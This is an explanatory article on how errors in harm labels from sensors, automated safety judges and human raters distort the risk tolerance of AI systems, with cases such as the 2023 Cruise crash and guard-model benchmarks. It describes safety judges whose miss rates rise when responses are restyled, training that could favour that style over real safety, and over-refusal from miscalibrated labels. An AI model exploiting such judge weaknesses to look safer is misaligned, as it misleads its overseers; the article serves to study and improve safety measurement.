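# How misreported harm labels bias AI systems trained to avoid harm

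## Background: harm labels, reporting errors and risk tolerance

AI systems commonly learn to avoid harm from records of past cases. Each record contains *harm labels*, which are judgements that an action, an output or a whole episode was harmful (1) or not (0). Some labels come from sensors, such as a contact switch on a robot arm or a monitor that counts failed payments. Others come from human raters or from *judges*, which are models or programs that decide automatically whether something was harmful. All of these sources miss some harms and report some that never happened. Because the system is trained on the labels and not the true outcomes, these errors carry over into its estimate of what is dangerous and change how much danger it accepts.

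Epidemiologists and computer scientists have studied errors of this kind mostly separately. Epidemiologists have long had to work with wrong diagnoses, and they were already discussing the problem when Diamond and Lilienfeld published *Misclassification errors in 2 x 2 tables with one margin fixed: some further comments* (1962). Computer scientists took it up later. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, credits the basic model to Dana Angluin and Philip Laird, who in 1988 studied what an algorithm can still learn when every training label has the same probability of being flipped at random. Keeping an AI system's harm below a limit requires results from both fields, but their terminology only partly overlaps.

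### Notation and a running example

Suppose an agent can carry out or decline each task it receives. It learns from the log of earlier tasks to predict how likely a new task is to do harm, and its designers tell it to decline when the predicted risk exceeds 5 percent. A task might be to delete old files from a shared drive, where harm means deleting something that somebody still needed.

Suppose the log holds 1,000 finished tasks of this kind, and suppose that a slow, careful investigation could establish what really happened in every one of them. The counts might be these:

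| True outcome | Label: harmful (1) | Label: harmless (0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The *miss rate*, *m*, is the share of true harms that are labeled "harmless". In the table it is 10 out of 50, or 0.20. Epidemiologists more often quote its complement, sensitivity. The *false-alarm rate*, *f*, is the share of harmless cases that are labeled "harmful", here 19 out of 950, or 0.02. Its complement is specificity. The share of "harmful" labels that are wrong is much higher than *f*, at 19 out of 59, or nearly a third, because harmless cases are so common that even a small error rate among them yields many wrong labels.

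The *Youden index* combines the two rates: *J* = 1 − *m* − *f*, which is 0.78 in the example. It equals the share of harmful tasks labelled harmful (80 percent) minus the share of harmless tasks labelled harmful (2 percent). Perfect labels have *J* = 1. At *J* = 0, harmful and harmless tasks are equally likely to be labelled harmful, so the labels contain no information. Theorists therefore usually assume that *m* and *f* add up to less than one, and *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) requires this for every individual case. Diochnos points out that one of the rates may still exceed one half if the other is small enough, so a detector that misses 60 percent of harms can give usable labels if it seldom raises a false alarm.

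*True risk*, *p*, is the probability that an action does harm. *Reported risk*, *q*, is the probability that it ends up with the label "harmful". The two are linked by

*q* = (1 − *m*)*p* + *f*(1 − *p*),

that is, the harms that the labels catch plus the harmless cases that they wrongly flag. Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, use the same formula for the prevalence of a disease in medical records. For the file-deletion tasks *p* is 5 percent and *q* is 5.9 percent. An ordinary predictor trained on the log estimates *q*, and a bigger network or a longer log only makes it a better estimate of *q*. To learn *m* and *f*, the designers need an *audit sample*: cases that they choose by a known random rule and re-examine with a more reliable method.

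The agent's *risk tolerance* is the highest true risk at which it still acts, which can differ from the limit its designers set. In the example, the designers set a limit of 5 percent, but a task with a true risk of exactly 5 percent appears in the labels as 5.9 percent, so the agent declines it. Its tolerance is therefore below the limit. With more misses and fewer false alarms, it could be above the limit instead. A tolerance that is too low produces *over-refusal*, where the agent declines harmless tasks because it treats them as harmful.

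Errors that look random average out over a long log only if misses and false alarms are equally numerous. Goldstein and colleagues calculate that with a miss rate of 30 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, a true rate of 25 percent is recorded correctly, but a true rate of 10 percent is recorded as 16 percent. More data does not help, because a systematic error of this sort would remain even in an infinitely large study, as the European Food Safety Authority notes in its *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*.

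### How harm labels enter training

The simplest method is a classifier with a threshold. Developers collect labelled cases, train a model to score new ones, and block or decline whatever scores above the threshold. The running example works this way, as do many chatbot filters. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small filter trained on labels from a larger "teacher" model, Llama Guard 3. The developers combine the filter's seven outputs into one decision, blocking the text if any harm category scores above the threshold. Wrong labels from the teacher affect the scores but not the threshold, so the same threshold ends up corresponding to a different true risk.

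In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of a language model's responses, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred response the higher score. The language model is then trained to produce responses that score well. *Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2023) uses a reward model to score helpfulness and a separate *cost model* to score harmfulness.

The cost model learns from comparisons of which of two responses is safer, and from harm labels, which mark each response as safe or unsafe on its own. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), each labelled response adds a term −log σ(*s* · *c*) to the loss that training minimises. Here *c* is the response's cost score, *s* is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The term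 is small when *c* has the same sign as *s*, so training pushes the scores of responses labelled unsafe above zero and the others below it. Comparisons cannot do this alone, because adding the same amount to both scores in a pair leaves the comparison unchanged. Harm labels tie the zero point to the boundary between harmful and harmless responses, and a wrong label pushes a response's score towards the wrong side of zero.

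The third route is *constrained reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can while keeping its expected recorded harm under a limit. It learns a *policy*, the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses actions. *SGPC* (2026), a paper on making such training more stable, gives the standard formulation, a constrained Markov decision process. This has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state, a reward function, a cost function, a discount factor that gives later steps less weight, and a cost limit *d*. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost does not exceed *d*. If the cost at each step is a harm label, a missed harm adds nothing to the total, and a false alarm adds as much as a correctly recorded harm would.

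A cost limit of this kind applies to an average. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a controller that has to keep an industrial process below a maximum temperature. The controller incurs a high cost whenever the temperature gets too high, but the constraint only keeps the expected cost low over many episodes and does not forbid any single violation. Designers also don't always have a cost function. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) deals with the case where training has to infer both the cost function and the limit, so mistaken judgements can affect both.

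In practice developers combine these routes. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to be harmless but could not guarantee this for all possible responses, so they limited the expected score from the cost model instead. They then used the Lagrangian method, a standard technique for optimising under constraints, to turn the limit into an adjustable penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the same trade-off between reward and cost but applies it while the model generates an answer, without changing the model's weights. Chittepu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, replace the limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability. This guarantee is stronger, but it still applies to the learned cost score, so if the labels behind that score are wrong,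 the harm it was meant to exclude can occur even when the guarantee holds.

### Nondifferential and differential error

So far *m* and *f* have been single numbers, which assumes that every task has the same chance of a wrong label. Epidemiologists have terms for whether such an assumption holds in their studies, which typically compare how many people fall ill with and without some exposure, such as night work. *Information bias*, a chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), defines errors in diagnosis as *nondifferential* if they are equally likely in exposed and unexposed people and *differential* if they are not. For instance, women who work night shifts may be less likely to attend breast cancer screening, in which case doctors will miss more of their cancers.

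For an AI system, the action corresponds to the exposure, harm to the disease, and the harm label to the diagnosis. Epidemiologists also worry about errors in recording the exposure, but these are mostly not a problem here because an agent's log normally records which action it took. Errors in harm labels are nondifferential when *m* and *f* are the same for every action, case, group and policy, and differential when either rate varies among cases with the same true outcome. Nondifferential error can be large, and *m* and *f* can differ from each other.

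Whether errors are differential depends on what is being compared. *A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications* defines the property relative to a set of background characteristics. For example, a judge that overlooks more harm in long tasks than in short ones makes differential errors across tasks, but its errors may still be nondifferential between two *actions* when the tasks compared are of equal length. Epidemiologists use a separate term, *dependent*, for errors in two measurements that tend to occur together.

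Nondifferential errors in the outcome are expected to bias a comparison towards "no difference", according to IARC, whereas differential errors can bias it in either direction. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI benchmarks. It argues that random, symmetric label swaps could only have shrunk the gap it measured in models' safety performance, but that errors which depend on a model's score could have enlarged it.

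Nondifferential error still matters for a risk limit, because a limit of 5 percent applies to a single rate, not a comparison between two. *RoB-SPEO*, a tool from the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization for judging studies of prevalence, states that even nondifferential error makes a prevalence too high or too low. An agent trained on labels with uniform errors can rank its actions correctly by danger and still be wrong about how dangerous each one is. With differential error, it can get the ranking wrong as well.

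Designers seldom know which kind of error their labels have. Goldstein and colleagues consider differential error the most defensible default because studies that check labels against the truth are expensive and therefore small, so they rarely estimate error rates precisely enough to show that the rates are equal.

### The machine-learning terms

Computer scientists call wrong labels *label noise* and classify it by what the probability of an error depends on. In Angluin and Laird's model, every label is equally likely to be wrong, so *m* and *f* are equal. Under *class-conditional noise*, *m* and *f* may differ, but *m* is the same for all harmful cases and *f* is the same for all harmless ones. This is close to what epidemiologists call nondifferential error. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, describe this model as an approximation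 of real-world label errors and write its rates as a transition matrix. For the table above, the matrix's rows would be 0.80 and 0.20 for harmful tasks, and 0.02 and 0.98 for harmless ones.

Under *instance-dependent noise*, error rates vary with the features of the case. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is easier to mislabel than a clear one. Instance-dependent noise roughly corresponds to differential error, but the term is used inconsistently. Menon and colleagues use it for errors that are equally likely in both directions on any given case, and use a longer name for the general situation. According to *Fair-OBNC* (2024), researchers on algorithmic fairness also apply it to error rates that differ between social groups. The broader categories are inconsistent too. Diochnos classes noise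 that varies with a case's features as "noisy at random", whereas an earlier taxonomy classed it as "not at random". Checking which variables the error rates depend on is therefore safer than relying on the name.

The match is also loose because many noisy-label models include an input and a label but no action. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) adds an action, the treatment a person receives. Its error rates depend on the treatment but are the same for everyone who receives it. An epidemiologist would call this differential error, though within each treatment it is ordinary class-conditional noise.

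Label errors can also depend on the rater, and *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) treats this as a separate category. If careful and careless raters receive tasks at random, their errors can combine into one overall *m* and *f*. If the careless raters handle all the file deletions, the error is differential, even though each rater treats file deletions the same as any other task.

Much noisy-label theory concerns picking the more likely of two classes, which means using a cut-off of one half. Menon and colleagues prove that this is the only cut-off that remains correct when, for each case, errors are equally likely in both directions. Limits on harm are usually far lower, at 5 percent in the running example, so this guarantee does not cover them.

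## Tracing errors made by sensors and automated judges

A harm label comes at the end of a chain. An event happens, a sensor or monitor detects it, software or a person classifies it, an entry goes into a record, and a script turns the record into a training label. To find out where misses and false alarms come from, designers can write out this chain for their own system. At every link they can ask how a real harm could drop out, how a false one could get in, and whether either depends on what the system did. For the file-deletion agent, the ways in and out might look like this:

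| Link | How a real harm drops out | How a false harm gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Event to detection | Nobody looks for the file until months later | A network fault makes an existing file look missing |
| Detection to classification | The help desk files the complaint under "login problems" | The help desk files a complaint about a slow drive under "lost data" |
| Classification to record | An employee restores the file and closes the ticket without an entry | Somebody else deleted the file, but the entry names the agent |
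| Record to training label | The script skips entries with a blank field | The script marks a whole day's tasks harmful because one of them was |

Working out whether the errors depend on the agent's actions takes more thought. Suppose the agent deletes files from a busy project folder and from an archive. People notice a missing project file within hours, but they notice a missing archive file perhaps a year later, after the developers have built the training set. The same harm is then labeled 1 in the project folder and 0 in the archive, and the agent learns that archives are safe to clear out.

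Small errors also build up along the chain. Suppose each of the four links loses 5 percent of the harms that reach it and records half a percent of harmless cases as harms. Each link then has a Youden index, *J*, of 0.945. If the errors at a link depend only on what the previous link passed on, the indices multiply, because *J* is the determinant of a link's two-by-two matrix of rates. The whole chain then has *J* = 0.945⁴ ≈ 0.80, close to the 0.78 of the running example. The product cannot exceed its smallest factor, so improving the sensor helps little if the ticketing system behind it loses a third of the reports. The indices don't multiply this way when one feature of a case causes errors at several links.

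### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. The company later recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) attributes the car's movement after it stopped to the collision detection subsystem, which detects a crash and selects what the car does next. Often the car pulls over out of traffic, but sometimes it stays where it is.

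The car detected the impact but misclassified it, according to the engineering firm Exponent, whose root-cause analysis Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The software located the impact using the positions at which it had been tracking nearby objects just before contact. The pedestrian was lying in front of the car, with only a raised leg in view of the relevant laser sensors, and the tracking data placed her at the car's side. The software therefore classified the crash as a side impact. After a frontal impact the car would have made an emergency stop, but after a side impact it was programmed to move to the outermost lane and stop there. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software did not treat the position as a stopping place and the car started moving again.

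A sensor with a different purpose led the car to stop. It detected that one rear wheel was turning out of step with the others. The software treated the mismatch as a malfunction, and the car began an immediate stop about six seconds after hitting the pedestrian.

People then left the harm out of the written record. Operators of driverless cars must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Cruise's written report the next day omitted the dragging, and its ten-day report did not correct the omission, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise had given NHTSA a video that showed the dragging, but an analyst coding the written reports would not find it there.

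If a developer had trained a post-crash policy on the car's log, the policy would have learned that pulling over was right, because the entry would have described a side impact followed by the prescribed response. This error is differential because it depends on the kind of crash. According to the recall report, the fault could arise after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, which is when moving off is most dangerous.

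It was also very rare. Cruise estimated that a collision of this sort with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles in total, so one would expect between 0.05 and 0.5 such collisions. A log of that size would probably contain no example for a random audit to find. Cruise spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations to make its estimate. But a reviewer with the chain written out could have asked, before any crash, what the classifier does when the sensors lose track of an object just before contact.

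### Unequal crash reporting

When researchers compare driverless cars with human drivers, most of the problems come from how crashes are recorded. From 2021, NHTSA required driverless-car operators to report incidents involving any physical contact. Human drivers typically have to report a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage. Many don't report even then, for instance because they fear higher insurance premiums, according to the trade publication Carrier Management. More than half of US crashes in 2019, and about a third of those with injuries, were never reported to the police, according to figures cited in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026).

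A study by three researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, gives the newest figures. They removed duplicate reports, incidents off public roads, incidents that were not crashes and those in which a human was driving, which left 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 159, or 22 percent. Only the robotaxi company Waymo publishes its mileage, so they could calculate a rate for Waymo alone. It was 1.28 crashes per million driverless miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years, excluding freeways.

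The size of this adjustment is easy to miss. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 crashes, over about 50 million miles. The first two rows below come from these figures, and the study reports the other two.

| What the comparison counts | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo relative to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported Waymo crashes; human crashes known to police | 7.4 | 4.06 | 83% higher |
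| The same, with the human count doubled for unreported crashes | 7.4 | 8.1 | 8% lower |
| Only crashes a reasonable person would report | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Only crashes with injuries | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |

Driverless cars look nearly twice as dangerous as human drivers in the raw records, but about a third as dangerous after adjustment. A system that used the raw records to learn when to hand control to a human would wrongly treat the human as the safer driver.

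The adjusted figures also have weaknesses. Doubling the human count assumes that the crashes drivers don't report resemble the minor collisions that companies must report, which Teoh and colleagues note may not be true. Their own method relies on short, partly redacted crash descriptions. When they checked their coding, they found notes of police involvement in 68 percent of the crashes coded as reportable, but also in 16 percent of those coded as not reportable. The injury comparison requires less judgement, but it includes only 14 Waymo crashes, and about half of the Waymo cars in reportable crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Earlier comparisons using other methods also favoured the driverless cars, one of them by 55 percent, so the direction of the result seems much more certain than its size.

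Since June 2025, federal rules have set a damage threshold for reporting less severe driverless crashes, which brings them closer to the rules for human drivers. But the same bump will still cross the threshold more easily in a driverless car, because its exposed sensors are expensive. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* also warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed crash data may report more crashes than one that relies on conventional reports. Better monitoring can therefore make a fleet look more dangerous when its driving is no worse.

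### Miss and false-alarm rates of automated judges

An automated judge of text detects and classifies harm in one step. Researchers estimate its error rates by comparing its verdicts with human labels, which also contain errors.

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four openly available judges on 100 chatbot responses, half of which a majority of three human annotators had labelled harmful. Another language model then rewrote the responses in three ordinary styles without changing their meaning. New human labels matched the originals in at least 99 percent of cases, so the true harm stayed the same. The table gives each judge's rates on the original responses and on those rewritten in the style that raised miss rates the most.

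| Judge | *m*, original | *f*, original | *J*, original | *m*, restyled | *f*, restyled | *J*, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.82 |

Restyling responses barely changes WildGuard's *J*, but it can change how many responses WildGuard flags. Suppose 5 percent of a chatbot's responses are truly harmful. WildGuard would flag 16.3 percent of all responses with the original rates and 10.1 percent with the restyled rates. The chatbot would appear more than a third safer, even though the change of style prevented no harm. This matters even more when developers use a judge's verdicts as a reward, because training can then favour the style itself.

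With only fifty harmful responses in the sample, WildGuard's increase from one miss to six could be partly due to chance. Chance is a poor explanation for the HarmBench classifier's larger increase, from six misses to eighteen.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) used a larger collection, with about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks. Two small general-purpose language models made opposite kinds of errors as judges. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85 percent of harmless items and missed 8 percent of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10 percent and missed 54 percent. Stronger models did better. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, flagged 10 percent of harmless items and missed 19 percent of harmful ones. Guard models, which developers train specifically to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, but several of them missed more harm when the content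 fell outside the categories their documentation covers.

### Why published error rates do not carry over

The published rates for a judge's *m* and *f* vary too much between tests to use in the formula for reported risk. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful responses in the test by Eiras and colleagues and raised few false alarms. In *TRACE* (2026), which compares 18 guard models on prompts, reasoning and final answers, the ShieldGemma models have the opposite fault and block large amounts of safe content. The main error therefore depends on the test material as well as the judge.

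A judge's error rate also depends on which stage of a task it checks and on the subject matter. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that Llama Guard raised false alarms on 18.4 percent of safe robot tasks when it checked the planning stage, but on only 2.7 percent when it checked the perception stage. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are better at spotting explicit violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A chatbot that gives bad financial advice may therefore have fewer recorded violations than one that writes violent stories, regardless of which does more harm.

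Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree on how far to trust automated judges. One of them, *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, describes a check of 185 responses in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. A human annotator who did not know the judge's verdicts agreed closely with it on which responses were unsafe, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). The judge was about equally reliable across the language forms. A simple keyword detector did far worse, labelling under 1 percent of responses unsafe and missing most of the unsafe ones.

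*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), however, reports that four automated judges did little better than chance at matching 6,642 human labels. The labels were for responses to attempts to make language models comply with harmful requests. Accuracy depended on which model wrote the response. For plain harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45 percent of one model's responses and 58 percent of another's.

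Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from how the researchers chose the cases. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, humans labelled only responses that a different judge had flagged as harmful. This left out most of the obvious refusals, which any judge gets right, and kept the first judge's false alarms, which other judges tend to repeat. The result can't be used to estimate an overall miss rate, and it is weak evidence about ordinary conversations. It applies to developers who test a system by attacking it and count the flagged responses. In one such comparison, the attack with the highest success rate by the judge's count had the lowest once the researchers accounted for false alarms.

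The same study shows that a panel of judges is a weak safeguard because the judges tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Judges that were right 51 to 59 percent of the time overall were right only 17 to 30 percent of the time on cases that the others got wrong. If their mistakes were independent, the two rates would be the same. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were mostly wrong.

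One reason judges share mistakes is that they also learn from harm labels, so a judge's errors can come from the labels it was trained on. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets that developers use to train guard models. In one, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests were labelled "harmless". In the other, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled "harmful". Most of these labels are presumably correct, since a plain refusal does no harm. But a response can contain both refusal wording and harmful content, and guards trained on such data gave the wording too much weight and missed some of the harm. Smaller guards were generally more prone to this than larger ones from the same family. Guards trained on a third dataset, with more varied examples of safe responses, were much less prone to it.

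### Telling a noisy sensor from a biased one

Engineers loosely call a sensor noisy if its errors are nondifferential and biased if they are differential. Repeating a measurement can help tell the two apart by revealing random error. If an automated judge changes its verdict on the same text from one run to the next, at least part of its error is random, but a stable verdict reveals little about which kind of error the judge makes. When Hu repeated the tests with different random seeds, the models' error rates hardly changed, so a judge that wrongly flagged an item once would nearly always flag it again. Something about the item causes such an error, and the judge will probably misjudge similar items too.

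A more informative test is to change something that has no bearing on harm, such as the style or language of a response or the position of a camera. If the share of cases flagged as harmful shifts by more than chance would explain, the sensor is biased with respect to whatever changed. Designers can run this test without a complete set of true outcomes, but they need some assurance that the change did not affect the harm. Where they have true outcomes from an audit sample, they should compare *m* and *f* separately for each action, case type and version of the system, because overall accuracy can stay the same while misses rise and false alarms fall.

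A second instrument that works on a different principle also helps, as the wheel sensors did in the Cruise car. If both instruments are merely noisy, their disagreements will be spread across all kinds of cases. If the disagreements cluster in one kind of case, such as pedestrians on the ground or files in an archive, at least one of the instruments is probably biased there. Agreement is reassuring only if the two instruments don't share a weakness, and two judges trained on similar data may well share one.

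Sudden jumps in recorded harm can also come from changes in measurement. If a jump occurs on the day that a reporting rule, a sensor or a judge's software changes, while the system behaves as before, the measurement caused it. For example, the new damage threshold of June 2025 should lower the number of reported driverless crashes even if the cars drive as they did in May. Anyone training on records from before and after that date should treat them as coming from two different sensors.

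## Tracing errors made by human raters

The studies of automated judges above mostly treated human labels as correct. Human raters mislabel harm too, and some of what looks like mislabelling is honest disagreement about what counts as harm. Adding raters fixes only some of these problems, so designers need to know where a wrong label came from.

### Four sources of a wrong label

Suppose the designers of the file-deletion agent hire people to read its log and label each deletion. A label can go wrong in four ways:

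| Source | Example | If the same rater labels the case again | Does it count as error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | A rater means "harmful" but clicks "harmless" | The rater probably corrects it | Always |
| Unstable judgement | A rater has no settled view on whether old drafts matter, and goes by the wording of the log | The answer may change | Yes, because the label depends on something other than the harm |
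| Wrong question | Raters pick the less harmful of two deletions, and a script records it as "harmless" | The answer stays the same | Yes, once developers use the answer as a harm label |
| Difference of values | One rater objects to deleting personal photos from a work drive; another thinks they never belonged there | The answer stays the same | Only relative to a definition of harm that somebody has chosen |

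As with automated judges, asking human raters the same question again can expose slips and unstable judgements, but not a badly chosen question or a difference of values. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly treats inattention, mistakes and unclear guidelines as noise that developers can generally fix, and disagreement rooted in personal beliefs as a signal that they should record and analyse.

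How much error a dataset contains depends on what its users take to be the truth. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, applied two definitions of error to the same labels. Four people each judged 500 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other. Two months later they reviewed all the labels, including their own, without knowing who had given them. When the researchers counted every departure from the consensus as an error, the odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items. When they counted only labels that the rater later rejected, error rates hardly differed between items but differed greatly between raters. The ninefold figure is partly circular, since the researchers used the labels to decide which items were ambiguous. Still, where the errors appeared depended heavily on the definition, and judgments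 of harm leave more room for interpretation than judgments about whether one sentence follows from another.

Simple mistakes by raters seem to be the smaller part of the problem. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared chatbot responses. Raters disagreed on more than 30 percent of the examples, and simple mistakes explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

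### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for unstable judgements by searching two datasets for people who had rated the same thing more than once. In one of the datasets, PRISM, people score chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. One rater gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers concluded that the rater had no real opinion to report in 25 of the 44 cases, and had formed one on the spot from whatever stood out at the time in another 14. These are the researchers' interpretations, and they apply only to the contradictory cases.

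The second dataset, PluriHarms, is closer to harm labelling: 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts asked for essentially the same thing in different words. In 16.7 percent of the comparisons, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The average score also fell from 79.6 to 64.7 between those two versions, so the wording influenced the group and not just a few careless people. Human raters can evidently react to style much as automated judges do.

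Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether unstable raters lean in one direction. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio well below 1 means that the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme, which the researchers took as a sign of consistency.

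Raters with below-median ratios, the more consistent half, gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than those with above-median ratios. Filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict, harmful or harmless, on 18.6 percent of prompts. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about half of the 13-point gap, or 6 to 7 points, although the paper's summary also describes the full 13 points as a shift caused by filtering.

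To simulate small panels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent ones flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent ones flipped it on 11. Restricting the pool to either half of the raters can therefore change a five-person panel's verdict.

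Inconsistent raters tend to be permissive, so their errors don't cancel out as the dataset grows. If the consistent raters are right about what is harmful, the inconsistent ones raise the miss rate, *m*, and make a system trained on their labels more tolerant of risk.

But the consistent raters may not be right. The ratio counts all variation within a theme as inconsistency, although some prompts on a theme are more harmful than others. A rater who gives 90 to everything about self-harm, including a request for advice on preventing it, gets a low ratio. A better judge would score prevention lower than encouragement, and so get a higher ratio and a lower average score. Some of the lean toward permissive scores could be good judgement like this, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone.

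Developers can't easily screen out inconsistent raters when hiring, because age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest instead repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that raters don't answer from memory. Repeating identical items also avoids the weakness of the ratio, because the harm can't have changed between the two ratings.

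### "Safer" does not mean "safe"

Some of the most widely used safety data comes from raters who were asked to compare two responses, not to judge whether either was harmful. Raters picked the safer response for the dataset PKU-SafeRLHF and the more helpful one for most of HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, checked what the preferred and rejected responses were actually like. They had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, classify each response as safe or unsafe. It judged 82.2 percent of the preferred responses in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe, and 87.2 percent of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF safe. Together with the other percentages they publish, these figures imply the following breakdown:

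| Verdicts on the pair | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response safe, rejected response unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Preferred response unsafe, rejected response safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

The last row shows that raters almost never preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, which suggests that Kumar and colleagues are wrong to call the PKU-SafeRLHF labels "effectively inverted". In most pairs both responses were unsafe, so the safer one was unsafe too. The raters correctly identified the safer response, and their choices are wrong only when used as labels for whether a response is harmful.

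A developer might mark every preferred response "harmless" and every rejected one "harmful". If GPT-4o-mini's verdicts are correct, the resulting labels would have a miss rate of 0.46 and a false-alarm rate of 0.11 in PKU-SafeRLHF. In HH-RLHF, they would have a miss rate of 0.34 and a false-alarm rate of 0.48, for a Youden index of only 0.18. The errors would mostly be harmful responses marked harmless in PKU-SafeRLHF, and harmless responses marked harmful in HH-RLHF. Dai and colleagues avoided this problem in Safe RLHF by collecting a separate harm label for each response.

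The checking model, GPT-4o-mini, was itself biased towards labelling responses safe. Two of the researchers labelled 200 other responses by hand, half of which GPT-4o-mini had labelled safe. They disagreed with it on 14, and in 13 of those cases it had labelled an unsafe response safe. The 82.2 percent is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, and the 87.2 percent is probably too high. If 13 percent of its "safe" labels were also wrong for HH-RLHF, about 76 percent of the rejected responses would be safe. The real figure is probably between 76 and 87.2 percent, because the hand-labelled responses all answered prompts from safety tests, which draw harmful responses more often than ordinary conversation does.

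Chehbouni, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited HH-RLHF partly by hand. They concentrated on its "harmless" portion, for which crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful responses and then picked the more harmful of two. Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of the responses judged less harmful. Only 11.8 percent were what one would want from a safe chatbot, such as a refusal or an explanation of why the request was harmful. Another 44.5 percent were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7 percent were harmful, but less so than the alternative. Training on these choices therefore rewards a model for such failures as well as for refusing.

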